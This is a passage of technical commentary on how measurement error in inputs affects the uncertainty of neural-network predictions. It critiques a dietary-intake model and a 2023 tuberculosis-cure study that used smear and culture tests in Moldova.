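The network did slightly better than the simple regression and tied with a regression with interactions chosen by cross-validation. The paper reports the same test error, to four decimal places, for a smaller, 19-term version of that second regression, which may be a copying mistake. All the test errors are within 0.2 of one another, which makes little difference to a patient.

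Only part of the gap between the network's training and test errors comes from overfitting, although Spicker and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. The simple regression has about a dozen coefficients fitted to 8,442 people, so it can hardly overfit, yet its error also rose, by 0.34, from training to test. The people in the test set were probably harder to predict. That leaves roughly 0.2 of the network's 0.53 increase for overfitting. If the errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval based on the averaged network's training error would still contain about 94% of the test values.

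In the training set, 1,076 people had given only one recall, which the researchers copied to fill in the missing second day. Their averages therefore have twice the error variance of a real two-day average, but the averaged network had no input indicating this. The regression with selected terms did have one, the number of recalls. None of the models received true intakes, so the survey cannot show how much the errors worsened the predictions.

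### Tuberculosis tests that are often wrong

In medicine, an input is often a test result that is either right or wrong, so a bell curve cannot describe its error. Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs*, with the records of 19,252 tuberculosis patients in Moldova. They predicted whether treatment would cure a patient, using what doctors knew 3, 4, 6 or 9 months after treatment began. Each time point had its own LSTM, a network that reads a sequence of records. Their uncertainty calculation would also work for other types of network, such as feedforward networks.

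Doctors monitor treatment with two tests for the bacteria. A smear, which is examined under a microscope, is quick and cheap. It detects only 64% of infections but correctly clears 98% of people without the bacteria. A culture, which grows the bacteria in a laboratory, is far more accurate but takes about eight weeks. Kheirandish and colleagues treated cultures as perfect and used them to correct the smears in the training data. At prediction time, the latest smear had no culture result to correct it. The network was therefore trained on nearly error-free inputs but made predictions from noisy ones, which can make those predictions overconfident.

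Their remedy is to run the network on every possible value of the true result and weight each output by the probability of that value given the smear result. The figures of 64% and 98% are probabilities of the smear result given the true result, and converting them into these weights requires knowing how many patients still have the bacteria.

| Patients who still have the bacteria | Negative smears that are wrong | Positive smears that are wrong |
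|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 22% |
| 50% | 27% | 3% |

As with the thermometer, the same reading means different things in different populations. Treatment also changes the population from month to month by clearing the bacteria.

Suppose a patient has a negative smear, and the network gives a 95% chance of cure if the result is right and 27% if it is wrong. Ignoring test errors, the uncertainty is 0.05, meaning a 5% chance that the predicted outcome is wrong. Averaging the two probabilities, weighted by how likely the result is to be right or wrong, raises the uncertainty to 0.08 if 4% of negative smears are wrong and to 0.23 if 27% are. Kheirandish and colleagues approximate this average from the mean and variance of the network's scores, which gives an uncertainty of 0.26 in the last case. The exact average would need no more runs of the network, since the smear has only two possible results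 here.

To include uncertainty about the weights, they trained 100, 200 or 500 networks on random resamples of the data and averaged over those too. They then calculated each patient's uncertainty twice, with and without accounting for test errors. The larger the difference between the two numbers, the more the prediction depends on whether the smear was right. The difference tended to be large for patients whose predicted outcome would change with a different smear result, and was mostly small for the others.

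A doctor could use this to decide when to wait eight weeks for a culture. Kheirandish and colleagues illustrate the choice with five patients. The network predicted the right outcome for one patient at every time point, with or without the culture, and was wrong about another either way. Waiting would not have improved either prediction. The second of these cases shows that a robust prediction can be wrong. A fragile prediction might change from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the difference between the two uncertainties does not measure the risk of error.

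The method's success at finding fragile predictions is partly a result of how it was tested. The difference in uncertainty and the change in predicted outcome both come from running the same networks on both possible smear results, so they are bound to be related. It is also unclear which of the four models depends most on the smears. The paper names the nine-month model, but its previous sentence treats a small difference as a sign of sensitivity, when a large one would be, so the ranking may be reversed.

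Kheirandish and colleagues also report that their ensembles did better than Monte Carlo dropout, because more of the ensembles' wrong predictions had high uncertainty. This comparison left out the test errors. It also considered only wrong predictions, so a method that gave every patient the maximum uncertainty of 0.5 would have scored perfectly but been useless to a doctor.

These records would allow a better test, because the culture result eventually arrives. Researchers could take the patients whose stated uncertainty was about 0.2 when only the smear was available, and check whether the predicted outcome was wrong for about 20% of them. They could repeat the check for patients whose culture contradicted the smear. Kheirandish and colleagues used the cultures to see which predictions would change, but did not compare the stated uncertainties with error rates in this way.
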